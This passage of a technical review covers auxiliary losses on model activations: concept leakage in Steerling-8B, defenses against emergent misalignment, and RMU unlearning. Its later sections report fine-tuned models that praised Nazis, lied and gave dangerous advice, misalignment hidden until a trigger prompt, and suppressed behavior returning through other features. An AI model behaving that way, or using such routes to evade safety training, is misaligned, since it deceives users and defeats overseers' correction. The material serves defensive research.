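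Hu and colleagues' results also suggest keeping REPA on but changing the layer it applies to. Their method applies it more often to layers with a higher cosine similarity. In their smallest model, the favored layer moved from 9 to 4 and then to 2. On SiT-XL/2, the method reached an FID of 7.24 at 400K steps, about as good as HASTE. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) likewise moved the loss from layer 13 to layer 9 over the first 50K steps, and found that the reverse schedule was significantly worse. When REPA seems to stop helping, part of the reason may be that it is applied to the wrong layer.

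In the experiments of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, the cosine turned negative at roughly the step where the FID curves separated. But they saw this in one model, at one block, with two stopping points, and much else about a network changes over 400K steps. A proper test would vary the stopping point in several models and check whether the best one follows the cosine. Wang, Chen and colleagues got good results without measuring gradients. Their full method, which also gives more weight to patches that are still far from the target, phases the loss out once the distance to the teacher's features stops falling. The exact timing hardly mattered for their model, since phasing the loss out by this rule at step 104K gave an FID of 18.02, and phasing it out by hand between 200K and 250K gave 17.85.

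Some developers drop the alignment loss partway through training. Motif Technologies' *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter text-to-video model whose first three training stages, at a resolution of 144p, used REPA with DINOv2 as the teacher for images and V-JEPA, a video encoder, for clips. The company dropped the loss from the 360p stage onward, citing evidence that alignment becomes counterproductive. Drawing on work by Singh and colleagues, it also wanted to stop before fine spatial structure became important, because V-JEPA's features were spatially fragmented. The model's text encoder changed at the same stage as the resolution, so we can't tell from the finished model's quality how much dropping the loss contributed.

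## Training a language model to represent labelled concepts

REPA trains a network to match another network's features, which people may not be able to interpret. An auxiliary loss can instead train activations to match labels that people can read, so that one activation is high when, for example, a text is about sports. But training on the task may also store information in that activation that the label doesn't describe.

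### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) proposes image classifiers that work in two stages. The first stage predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs. The second stage predicts the answer, such as how severe the osteoarthritis is, from those concepts alone. A doctor can read the predicted concepts to see why the model gave a severity grade, and can correct any concepts that are wrong.

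There are three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of a first stage that has already been trained. In joint training, both stages learn together from a weighted sum of the concept loss and the task loss, so the concept loss is an auxiliary loss on activations that also receive the task gradient.

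Suppose every X-ray in a set shows bone spurs, and half also show worn cartilage. Worn cartilage determines which of two grades is correct, but it is not on the list of concepts. If the activation for bone spurs is 0.99 on every image, the concept loss is −log 0.99, or 0.010 nats. Because the activation is the same for both grades, the second stage can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, so the task loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

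Now suppose that the activation is 0.99 when the cartilage is healthy and 0.95 when it is worn. The average concept loss rises to 0.031, but a second stage with large enough weights can use the gap to get every grade right. Joint training therefore favors this solution at any λ below about 33. With a narrower gap, such as activations of 0.99 and 0.985, the concept loss rises by only 0.0025.

Concept leakage is a form of superficial satisfaction in which the concept loss is low but the label describes only part of the information in the activation. For example, a doctor who reads any activation above 0.5 as "bone spurs present" would find every label correct, yet the grade would depend on information about cartilage that the same activation carries. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) identified this problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. *Towards learning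 to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an extreme case, in which concepts that are uninformative about the answer still lead to high accuracy.

Rounding each activation to 0 or 1 would remove the gap in the X-ray example, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that information can leak through rounded concepts too, and that making the concepts uncorrelated does not fully prevent this leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) examined which parts of the input the concept predictions depended on, and found that those parts did not correspond to anything meaningful.

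Independent training does not reward leakage, because the second stage is never trained on the first stage's activations. The drawback is that the second stage is also not trained on the imperfect predictions it will receive in use. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes another remedy, a side channel that lets the second stage use the image as well as the concepts. Information missing from the concept list can then reach the second stage without passing through the concepts.

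### How Steerling-8B works

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, combines both remedies. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* how they trained it to represent 33,732 labeled concepts. It is a text diffusion model, trained to fill in tokens that have been hidden at random.

The corpus was too large to label by hand, so a language model tagged 44 million short passages, a clustering algorithm grouped the tags into concepts, and a language model named the groups. A smaller model trained on the results then labeled the whole corpus, passage by passage. The experiment treats these predictions as the true labels, although they are noisy. When a language model rated how well they fit new passages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present, the average was 2.94.

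For each token, the layers of the network compute an activation h. An ordinary language model passes h straight to the output head. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- The known part, k̂, comes from a small network that reads h and gives each labeled concept an activation between 0 and 1. Every concept also has a learned vector, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its concept's activation.
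- The unknown part, û, works in the same way for 101,196 further concepts that have no labels.
- The residual, ε, is whatever remains: h − k̂ − û.

The output head is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the individual concepts and the residual. The model trains on four equally weighted losses. In the table, "backbone" means the stack of layers that computes h.

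| Loss | What lowers it | Trains the backbone? |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | Filling in the hidden tokens from h̄ | Yes |
| Concept | Activating the concepts that label the passage | Yes |
| Reconstruction | Bringing û closer to h minus the true known part | No |
| Independence | Reducing the correlation between k̂ and û | No |

Stop-gradients ensure that the last two losses update only the network that computes û. Without the stop-gradients, the backbone could lower the reconstruction loss by making h simpler, even if that made its text predictions worse. Of the three auxiliary losses, only the concept loss affects the backbone's training and can therefore conflict with the task objective there.

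The schedule for true labels is a compromise between independent and joint training. Training sometimes computes k̂ from the labels instead of the model's own activations, a technique called teacher forcing. The probability of doing so starts at 1, falls to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining, and reaches 0 during a later stage of 150 billion tokens, which Madsen and colleagues call mid-training. When k̂ is computed from the labels, the language modeling loss can't make it carry other information. This leakage becomes possible when k̂ is computed from the model's own activations, and by the end of mid-training every k̂ the output head receives is computed that way.

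### The residual makes the split exact whatever the concepts mean

Madsen and colleagues note that the three parts always add up to h, because the residual ε is whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two. The parts would still add up to h if k̂ were a random vector. Changing a concept's activation while holding ε fixed changes the output by the predicted amount, but if ε is recomputed afterwards, it cancels the change and the output stays the same.

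A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raised a similar worry when the model came out, that the concept loss "could make the model appear interpretable" even though the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The algebra alone doesn't rule this out. Dropout on the residual discourages it by randomly removing ε during training, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, so predictions get worse unless k̂ and û carry most of the information.

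Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts. The language modeling loss was clearly higher from the start and stayed higher. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, leveled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. They kept the residual because the model was less capable without it.

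### What went wrong in training

Two of the problems in pretraining had little to do with the auxiliary losses. Scores on MMLU and on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, peaked about midway through training and then declined. The team blamed a schedule that hid more and more of the text, and tested this by training the final checkpoint on another 10 billion tokens. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 41.6% when the share of hidden tokens varied evenly, but fell to 28.0% when it stayed around 80%. The model was also poor at mathematics and programming, which made up less than a tenth of the corpus.

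The other two problems concerned the concepts. The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the heavier masking and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. The share of true labels for known concepts had already reached its floor of 0.5 by the halfway point, so this schedule alone does not explain the timing. The corresponding schedule for the unknown part was still falling, and the masking was still getting heavier.

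In mid-training, the team changed both schedules and replaced the independence loss with a version that added a term for the correlation between k̂ and the residual. The old version had not constrained the residual. Since ε contains h, the new term may also train the backbone. The independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55, but the team made these changes together, so it is impossible to tell which one helped. The loss rose to 2.86 when they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, even though the same losses were still in use.

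The fourth problem appeared when Madsen and colleagues used the concept vectors to steer the model. If a concept's vector is how the model represents that concept, adding the vector to the hidden state should make the model write about it. They tested this with 72 concepts and had a language model grade the results from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than naming and describing it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). For roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, the concept's own activation stayed near zero however strongly they added the vector.

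Detecting a concept and contributing to the output are separate functions in this design. The concept loss trains the network that detects the concept from h, but nothing requires that network to respond to the vector that the concept adds to k̂. The team addressed this by training for steering directly. One loss rewards the concept's activation when they add its vector, and another rewards words associated with the concept.

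In a trial on 10 billion tokens, the steering losses raised the grade for writing from 0.99 to 1.14 and the grade for expressing the concept from 1.21 to 1.24, with little change on ordinary benchmarks. The final mid-trained model scored 1.06 for writing and 1.25 for expressing the concept. The harmonic mean of these two grades was 1.148, slightly below the 1.156 that prompting the pretrained model achieved.

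In an ablation with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of true labels fed in fell to zero during pretraining instead of stopping at 0.5. The language modeling loss and benchmark scores did not change, but the match between the concepts' vectors and their names, rated from 1 to 5, stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7. This is probably because feeding in the labels ties each vector to the passages that contain its concept, while using the model's own activations does not necessarily do so.

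### Would the interpretability metrics detect leakage?

Madsen and colleagues recognize leakage as a danger. In their example, an activation with the label "sports" also encodes gender. The effect of changing the activation would still be exactly what the decomposition predicts, but the label would be incomplete. They report four measures of interpretability:

| Metric | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned |
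|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

The first two metrics are training losses measured on new text, and the reconstruction loss directly encourages a high value of the third. None of the four metrics tests for leakage.

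A low concept loss is compatible with leakage, as the X-ray example showed, and Steerling's version leaves the activations especially free. Labels apply to whole passages, so the loss combines the activations k_t of a concept at the hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

k_passage = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

If the concept is present and its activation at one token is 0.99, the loss is at most 0.010, whatever its activations at the other tokens. A passage of web text has around 150 tokens, so dozens of activations labelled "sports" could take any value between 0 and 1 and encode something other than sports.

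It is not even clear from the concept loss that the model detects concepts well. The loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given passage. The labeling model assigned 4.93 million labels to about 597,000 test passages, or roughly 8.3 per passage. Suppose a model ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, q = 8.3/33,732 ≈ 0.00025. Its loss would be

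−q·log q − (1 − q)·log(1 − q) ≈ 0.0023

To three decimal places this is 0.002, the same as Steerling's score. Steerling may detect concepts far better than a constant guess, but the difference isn't visible at this level of rounding. Recall and precision for individual concepts would be more informative, though some correct detections would count as errors because the labels are incomplete.

The independence loss compares the known part with the unknown part, so it does not directly measure leakage, which depends on what the known part contains. If information about gender moved entirely from û into the activation for sports, the correlation between the two parts could fall, improving the metric despite the leakage. The metric also detects only linear relationships and depends on scale, so halving û would reduce it to a quarter of its value. In the smaller diffusion models, the metric fell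 by a factor of three to ten during the final phase of training, when the team also limited each prediction to its strongest concepts.

Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from the labeled part k̂ and the unlabeled part û together, measured in absolute values. It would be close to 1 for a model that put everything into û. It can also be close to 1 when the two parts cancel. If k̂ contributes +10, û contributes −10 and the residual contributes 1, the metric is 20/21, or about 0.95, although the residual alone determines the result. A rise from 0.85 to 0.89 therefore does not establish that the labeled concepts account for more of the output.

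Known concept alignment is the metric that comes closest to an independent check. A language model rates how well the tokens that a concept's vector makes most likely match the concept's name. No pretraining loss targets this directly, although one of the steering losses in mid-training does something similar. A high rating is evidence that the vector has roughly the right meaning. But the metric doesn't measure the activation that multiplies the vector, where leakage can occur.

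The team also showed people words that occur unusually often in passages with a given label and asked them to rate possible names for that label. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This supports the quality of the names, but the study tested them against the corpus, not against Steerling's activations.

A test for leakage would check whether the concept's activation still predicts something else, such as gender, among passages with the same label. There are also more general measures, including the one based on information theory in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Madsen and colleagues do not report a test of this kind.

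### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes "a small, fixed per-backbone offset on compute-optimal scaling", meaning that the offset does not grow with the model. They trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of several amounts of training computation, C, they found the model size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve in which that loss is proportional to C raised to a negative exponent, and used a second fit to estimate the loss the models would approach with unlimited parameters and data.

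| Model | Exponent | Limiting loss | 90% interval for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

Taken literally, these exponents mean that each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss of the concept models by a further 2% (autoregressive) or 4% (diffusion) relative to the ordinary models. The concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones and end up with a loss about 0.7 nats lower. There is no apparent reason why the module could make text that much more predictable, and the intervals for the limits overlap in both pairs.

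A better explanation for the steeper curves, which Madsen and colleagues also give, is that the module handicaps the smallest models. It has to cover the same 33,732 concepts at every model size. The smallest backbone has 9 million parameters and the module adds another 74 million, or 89% of the total, whereas in Steerling-8B the module accounts for about 4%. The smallest concept models therefore have an unusually high loss, which falls quickly as model size increases and the handicap shrinks. This could hide harm from the auxiliary losses themselves, whether that harm is constant or growing.

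The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. They list budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the ordinary models and 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for the concept models, so the two groups overlap over only about a factor of ten. Steerling-8B itself used 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest of these budgets, and has no counterpart without the module.

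Steerling's final loss was 2.72 nats, 0.11 above the 2.61 predicted by extrapolating a curve from smaller models. Those models also had the module, so the gap measures how well the curve extrapolates, not how much the module raises the loss. The comparison is rough because Steerling was trained on a different mixture of text and with a different masking schedule.

Benchmark comparisons can't isolate the module's effect on performance either. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% over seven tests, while six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation averaged 57.8%. Those six ranged from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The gap was larger after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests and five comparable models averaged 45.4%. The models differ in data, architecture and training budget, so the module could account for much of the gap or almost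 none of it.

The concept loss itself probably accounts for very little of the increase in language modeling loss. A model can reach a concept loss of about 0.0023 without detecting anything, so perfect detection would lower the combined objective by at most 0.0023 nats. If training finds the minimum of that objective, the concept loss cannot raise the language modeling loss by more than this. Real training may not find the minimum, and the size of the module, the dropout on the residual and the teacher forcing can also raise the language modeling loss. But with a weight of 1 on a loss averaged over 33,732 concepts, the labels constrain the backbone very weakly. Summing over the concepts instead of averaging would multiply the effective weight by 33,732, and the scaling comparison does not show how much that would raise the language modeling loss.

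## Regularising activations to prevent emergent misalignment

Guide Labs built labeled concepts into Steerling from the start of training. More often, developers fine-tune a model that already behaves well for a new purpose. An auxiliary loss can then penalize changes to the model's activations to try to preserve its good behavior. Researchers have tested this idea against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

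### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". It also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training data contained nothing of the kind (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training code was secure or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

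Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models and suggests that small models do not reliably show it. But *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in a model with half a billion parameters, and in small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on three new datasets. The training data matters. In the experiments described next, the same seven-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 4% of general questions after training on insecure code and to 25% after training on bad legal advice.

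### LDIFS, the KL penalty and preventive steering

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defenses that a company could apply whenever customers fine-tune its models. One of them, LDIFS, penalizes the squared distance between the model's activations and those of a frozen copy of the original:

L = L_task + λ·‖x_θ − x_θ₀‖²

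Here x_θ is the vector of concatenated activations from every fifth layer for every token, and x_θ₀ is the corresponding vector for the frozen copy.

LDIFS comes from work on image models. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) found that a model fine-tuned on one set of images became worse at recognizing others. For example, after training on photographs of house numbers, linear probes on the model's features lost an average of 8.7 percentage points of accuracy on other datasets. With LDIFS they lost 0.3, and accuracy on the house numbers fell only from 97.5% to 97.0%. In a similar experiment with satellite images, LDIFS kept the distance it penalizes lower than any other method did, even on images from other datasets.

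The KL penalty, which SafeGrad also used, compares the two models' next-token probabilities instead of their activations:

L = L_task + λ·D_KL(p_θ, p_θ₀)

The network can rearrange its activations at no cost as long as these probabilities stay the same.

Preventive steering is not a loss at all. During training, it adds a fixed vector e to the activation at one layer:

h̃ = h + α·e

Kaczér and colleagues computed e by having the model answer questions under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one, then subtracting the average activation under the helpful prompt from the average under the evil prompt. They add e to the activations during training, train on the task loss alone, and remove e afterwards. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to predict when the activation has an "evil" component of 1. Without steering, training changes the weights until they produce that component. If e already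 supplies it, the task loss doesn't push the weights to change, and the component returns to 0 when e is removed.

### Results on Qwen2.5

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each with 5,400 training examples of insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They asked the models 24 open-ended questions on general subjects, and GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

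They also asked 30 questions from the domain of the training data. Here they wanted the bad advice to survive, because a defense that prevents a model from learning bad legal advice may also prevent it from learning whatever else a customer wants to teach it. These are the results for the legal data, in percent:

| Defense | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Misaligned, legal |
|---|---|---|---|
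| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| LDIFS, λ = 1 | 26.8 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| Preventive steering, α = 5 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5 | 13.6 | 18.1 |
| 5% safe data, chosen at random | 2.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| 5% safe data, selected | 0.8 | 15.0 | 21.7 |

Inoculation prompting resembles steering but uses a written instruction. During training, the system prompt describes the model as an evil, malicious assistant, and this description is removed for evaluation.

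Every score in the table comes from a single training run. The paper lists the KL result for λ = 0.1 twice, once as 2.2% and once as 3.0%, so differences of about a point mean little. LDIFS probably did not make the model worse, even though its score is 1.5 points higher than with no defense. KL and steering lowered the score from 25% to 1 or 2%, which is far too large a drop to be noise of this size, and they had similarly large effects on the other three datasets.

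### What the flat response to λ means

Kaczér and colleagues tried the same five weights for LDIFS and the KL penalty. The table averages their results over the four datasets, in percent:

| λ | LDIFS, general | LDIFS, in-domain | KL, general | KL, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 19.5 | 36.0 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 19.1 | 36.0 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 19.9 | 36.0 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
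| 0.3 | 18.6 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 18.8 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The KL penalty goes from a mild effect to almost complete suppression within this range. LDIFS has no visible effect at any weight tested, although the largest is a hundred times the smallest.

One explanation is that the penalty was too small throughout. Mukhoti and colleagues searched weights up to 100 and settled on 10, but they rescaled each layer's features to length 1, which capped the squared distance at 4 per layer. The formula in Kaczér and colleagues' paper has no such rescaling, so the weights in the two papers are not comparable. If the code averages the squared differences instead of summing them, the penalty on a 300-token text is about 5.4 million times smaller, and λ = 1 could be negligible.

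The other explanation is that the harmful change requires little movement in the activations. Suppose that moving the activations by a distance m along some direction changes the task loss to c·(1 − m)², where c measures how much the task gains from the move. Adding a penalty of λm² puts the minimum at

m = c/(c + λ)

With λ = 1, a direction with c = 100 still moves 0.99 of the way, while one with c = 0.1 moves 0.09 of the way. A penalty on distance therefore suppresses the least useful changes first. If a small movement towards misalignment lowers the task loss a lot, misalignment could persist under a penalty that suppresses almost every other change.

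Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment requires only a small change to a model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that it can be caused by a single rank-1 adapter, an added matrix that can change a layer's output along only one direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared a generally misaligned model with one that gave bad advice in a single domain, and the generally misaligned model reached a lower loss. Citing the same work, Kaczér and colleagues add that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the parameters. But a small change to the parameters can still produce a large change in the activations, and an adapter limited to one direction can still move the activations far along it.

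The size of the penalised distance would distinguish between the two explanations. If the distance at λ = 1 was about the same as without LDIFS, the task overrode the auxiliary loss. If it fell sharply while the misalignment stayed, the model satisfied the loss only superficially. Kaczér and colleagues report neither this distance nor the gradient norm ratio, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

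The other scores make it more likely that the penalty was weak. If LDIFS had been strong enough to suppress the changes it penalised heavily, it should have hindered some kind of learning. Yet the model learned to give bad advice in all four domains, and it learned a task with redefined arithmetic symbols about as well as without LDIFS (29.4% against 30.0%). It would be a surprising coincidence if the activations had moved less without affecting any of these scores.

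LDIFS penalizes changes in every direction at the layers it is applied to, so a strong enough penalty would also have to affect whatever causes the misalignment there. No penalty weight tested in the experiment was large enough to change anything, so the results don't show what LDIFS would block first.

### Penalizing selected features

A narrower penalty on activations did work. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalized 20 features of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, using a sparse autoencoder to find them. This is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of many learned features, of which only a few are active at a time. They chose the features as follows:

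1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it is broadly misaligned, and find the features whose average activity changed most.
2. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations and check whether misalignment rises. Subtract it from the misaligned model's activations and check whether misalignment falls. (For features that had become less active, the signs are reversed.)
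3. Adjust the strength for each feature so that the text stays coherent, and keep the 20 with the largest effects.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra loss. For a feature that rises with misalignment, with activity z in the model under training and z₀ in the original, the penalty at each token is

max(0, z − z₀)²

The penalty is zero unless the feature becomes more active than in the original model. For features that become less active with misalignment, the penalty is instead max(0, z₀ − z)², which is zero unless the feature becomes less active than in the original model. The loss penalises no other changes.

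Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general prompts were misaligned. At λ = 1,000, 21% were misaligned. At λ = 100,000, 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the model was trained on bad advice in other domains or on vulnerable code. Averaged over six domains, λ = 13,000 cut misalignment by 93%, while performance on the training task fell by 4% in relative terms. Penalizing random features or those that had changed most removed only part of the misalignment or none.

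These weights are at least a thousand times the largest that Kaczér and colleagues tried for LDIFS. The two penalties have different units, so this does not prove that LDIFS needed a larger weight. But if Ustaomeroglu and Qu had stopped at λ = 1, they would probably also have seen no change as they varied the weight.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied the penalty at layer 20 of 32, so its gradient reached only layers 1 to 20. When they froze the layers above, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence. Some of the incoherence at high penalty weights therefore seems to come from the upper layers adapting to the restricted activations below.

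All these results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty had a high weight. Freezing the upper layers did not prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the layer 20 activations with the original model's as it generated each token, the misalignment disappeared, so its cause was already present at layer 20. A new search at that layer found other features that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalizing these along with the original 20 kept the misalignment rate lower.

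The lower layers most likely learned to produce the same behavior through features outside the penalized set, much as the unwanted feature reappeared along a new direction in Fel and colleagues' linear model. The penalty therefore worked after one pass, but after several the model came closer to satisfying it only superficially.

### What the KL penalty and steering cost

To test whether a defense blocks harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues created an arithmetic task with altered symbols. In the first altered tier, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy on this tier, but accuracy stayed at 0% with the KL penalty. On the two harder tiers, accuracy was 34% and 38% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 1% and 0% with the penalty.

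The original model considers the correct answers in this task very unlikely, so the KL term penalizes learning them. But its nominal weight of 0.1 doesn't fully explain a score of zero. If the original model gives an answer token a probability of 1 in 10,000, and both loss terms average over tokens, the combined loss is lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of about 0.9, whichever distribution comes first in the divergence. The KL term may therefore have had more effect than its weight suggests, perhaps because of how the code adds it up, or training may have ended before reaching the minimum.

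The KL penalty does not block all new learning. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning 41.6% and fine-tuning with the penalty 44.6%. The penalty's effect also depends on the text used to compute it. Kaczér and colleagues used the customer's own training data, so the penalty directly opposed what the model was learning from them. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo's team computed it on text from other domains, and their models gave bad medical advice but did not answer general questions in a misaligned way.

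Preventive steering did not hinder the altered arithmetic, and it raised the Faroese score to 48.9% on average over five runs, for reasons that Kaczér and colleagues can't fully explain. It failed in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics by rewarding correct, well-formatted answers, and tested it on 100 new problems. These are averages over three runs:

| Training | Accuracy |
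|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7% |
| With steering, α = 1 | 66.0% |
| With steering, α = 5 | 38.3% |
| With KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With KL penalty, λ = 1 | 61.3% |
| With 5% safe data, chosen at random | 91.3% |

At α = 1 the model gained nothing from training, and at α = 5 it ended up far worse than it started. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points at both strengths. Fine-tuning on examples uses correct text from a dataset, which the vector doesn't change, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts. With the vector added, few or none of those attempts were correct, which probably left almost nothing useful to reward.

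### Mixing in safe data

The defense that did best overall in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison leaves both the loss and the activations alone. It mixes ordinary, harmless conversations into the customer's data. Random conversations already worked fairly well, but in the smaller model they often made answers less coherent as their number grew. The team therefore selected the conversations with the help of several models that they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets:

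1. Compute the loss of the aligned model on each harmless answer, and the average loss of the misaligned models.
2. Score the answer by the difference between the two, divided by the aligned model's loss plus a small constant.
3. Discard refusals, which score highly but make the trained model less coherent.
4. Add the highest-scoring examples, equal to 5% of the customer's data.

A misaligned model would predict the answers to high-scoring examples badly, so learning to be misaligned in general would raise the loss on them. This pushes training toward keeping the bad behavior narrow. Averaged over the four datasets, the method cut general misalignment by 94% and left bad advice within the training domain about as common as before. It did not hinder the altered arithmetic either. Steering cut general misalignment slightly more, by 97%, but suppressed much of the in-domain behavior on three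 of the four datasets.

The advantage of selecting the data is less clear in Qwen2.5-32B. With 5% added to the legal data, selected examples left 4.0% of general answers misaligned, and random ones left 3.2%. On the medical data, selected examples did better, with 7.9% misaligned compared with 11.3% for random ones. With 50% added, selected examples did better on all four datasets. These results again come from single runs.

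Nobody has compared all the promising methods in one experiment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their feature penalty gave a better trade-off than KL, steering or inoculation prompting, but they did not test mixing in other data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in a model's reports about itself worked better than mixing in harmless instructions in an experiment on GPT-4.1. Training less may also be enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned, and that stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance.

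Mixed-in data may also hide the misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt told the model to write its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 25% were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with harmless recipes for other dishes. It gave misaligned answers only when a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

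Harmless data made up an even smaller share of Kaczér and colleagues' mixtures, about 5%, and their general questions came from the same standard set, so their low scores could hide the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues chose their harmless data without the loss comparison, and examples selected with it might do better. They also found hidden misalignment after inoculation prompting, but they did not test LDIFS, the KL penalty, steering or blocking features.

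## Altering activations to remove hazardous knowledge and harmful output

While LDIFS and similar defenses are designed to keep a model's activations from changing, two safety methods from 2024 deliberately change them, but only on dangerous text. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and circuit breakers are meant to prevent harmful output regardless of what the model knows. Both methods did well in their original tests, but later studies found that a little further training restores much of what they had suppressed.

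Both methods replace the task loss with a retention term, which penalizes changes in the activations on ordinary text. (LDIFS is in effect a retention term used alone.) The conflict here is between disrupting activations on dangerous text and preserving them on everything else.

### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to what an attacker would need but safe to publish. RMU is their method for lowering a model's score on the biology and cybersecurity questions without making it worse at anything else. It uses a frozen copy of the model and a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training:

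L = L_forget + α·L_retain

- L_forget is the average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text
- L_retain is the average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the tokens of ordinary text

Here h is the model's activation at one chosen layer, h₀ is the frozen copy's activation for the same token, and c sets the length of the target vector.

The direction of u hardly matters. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction chosen to make the model resemble a novice. Li and colleagues then found that the effect came from making the activations longer, so they switched to a random direction. Later layers have trouble processing these long activations. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues) shows mathematically that this steering makes a model less confident about its next token.

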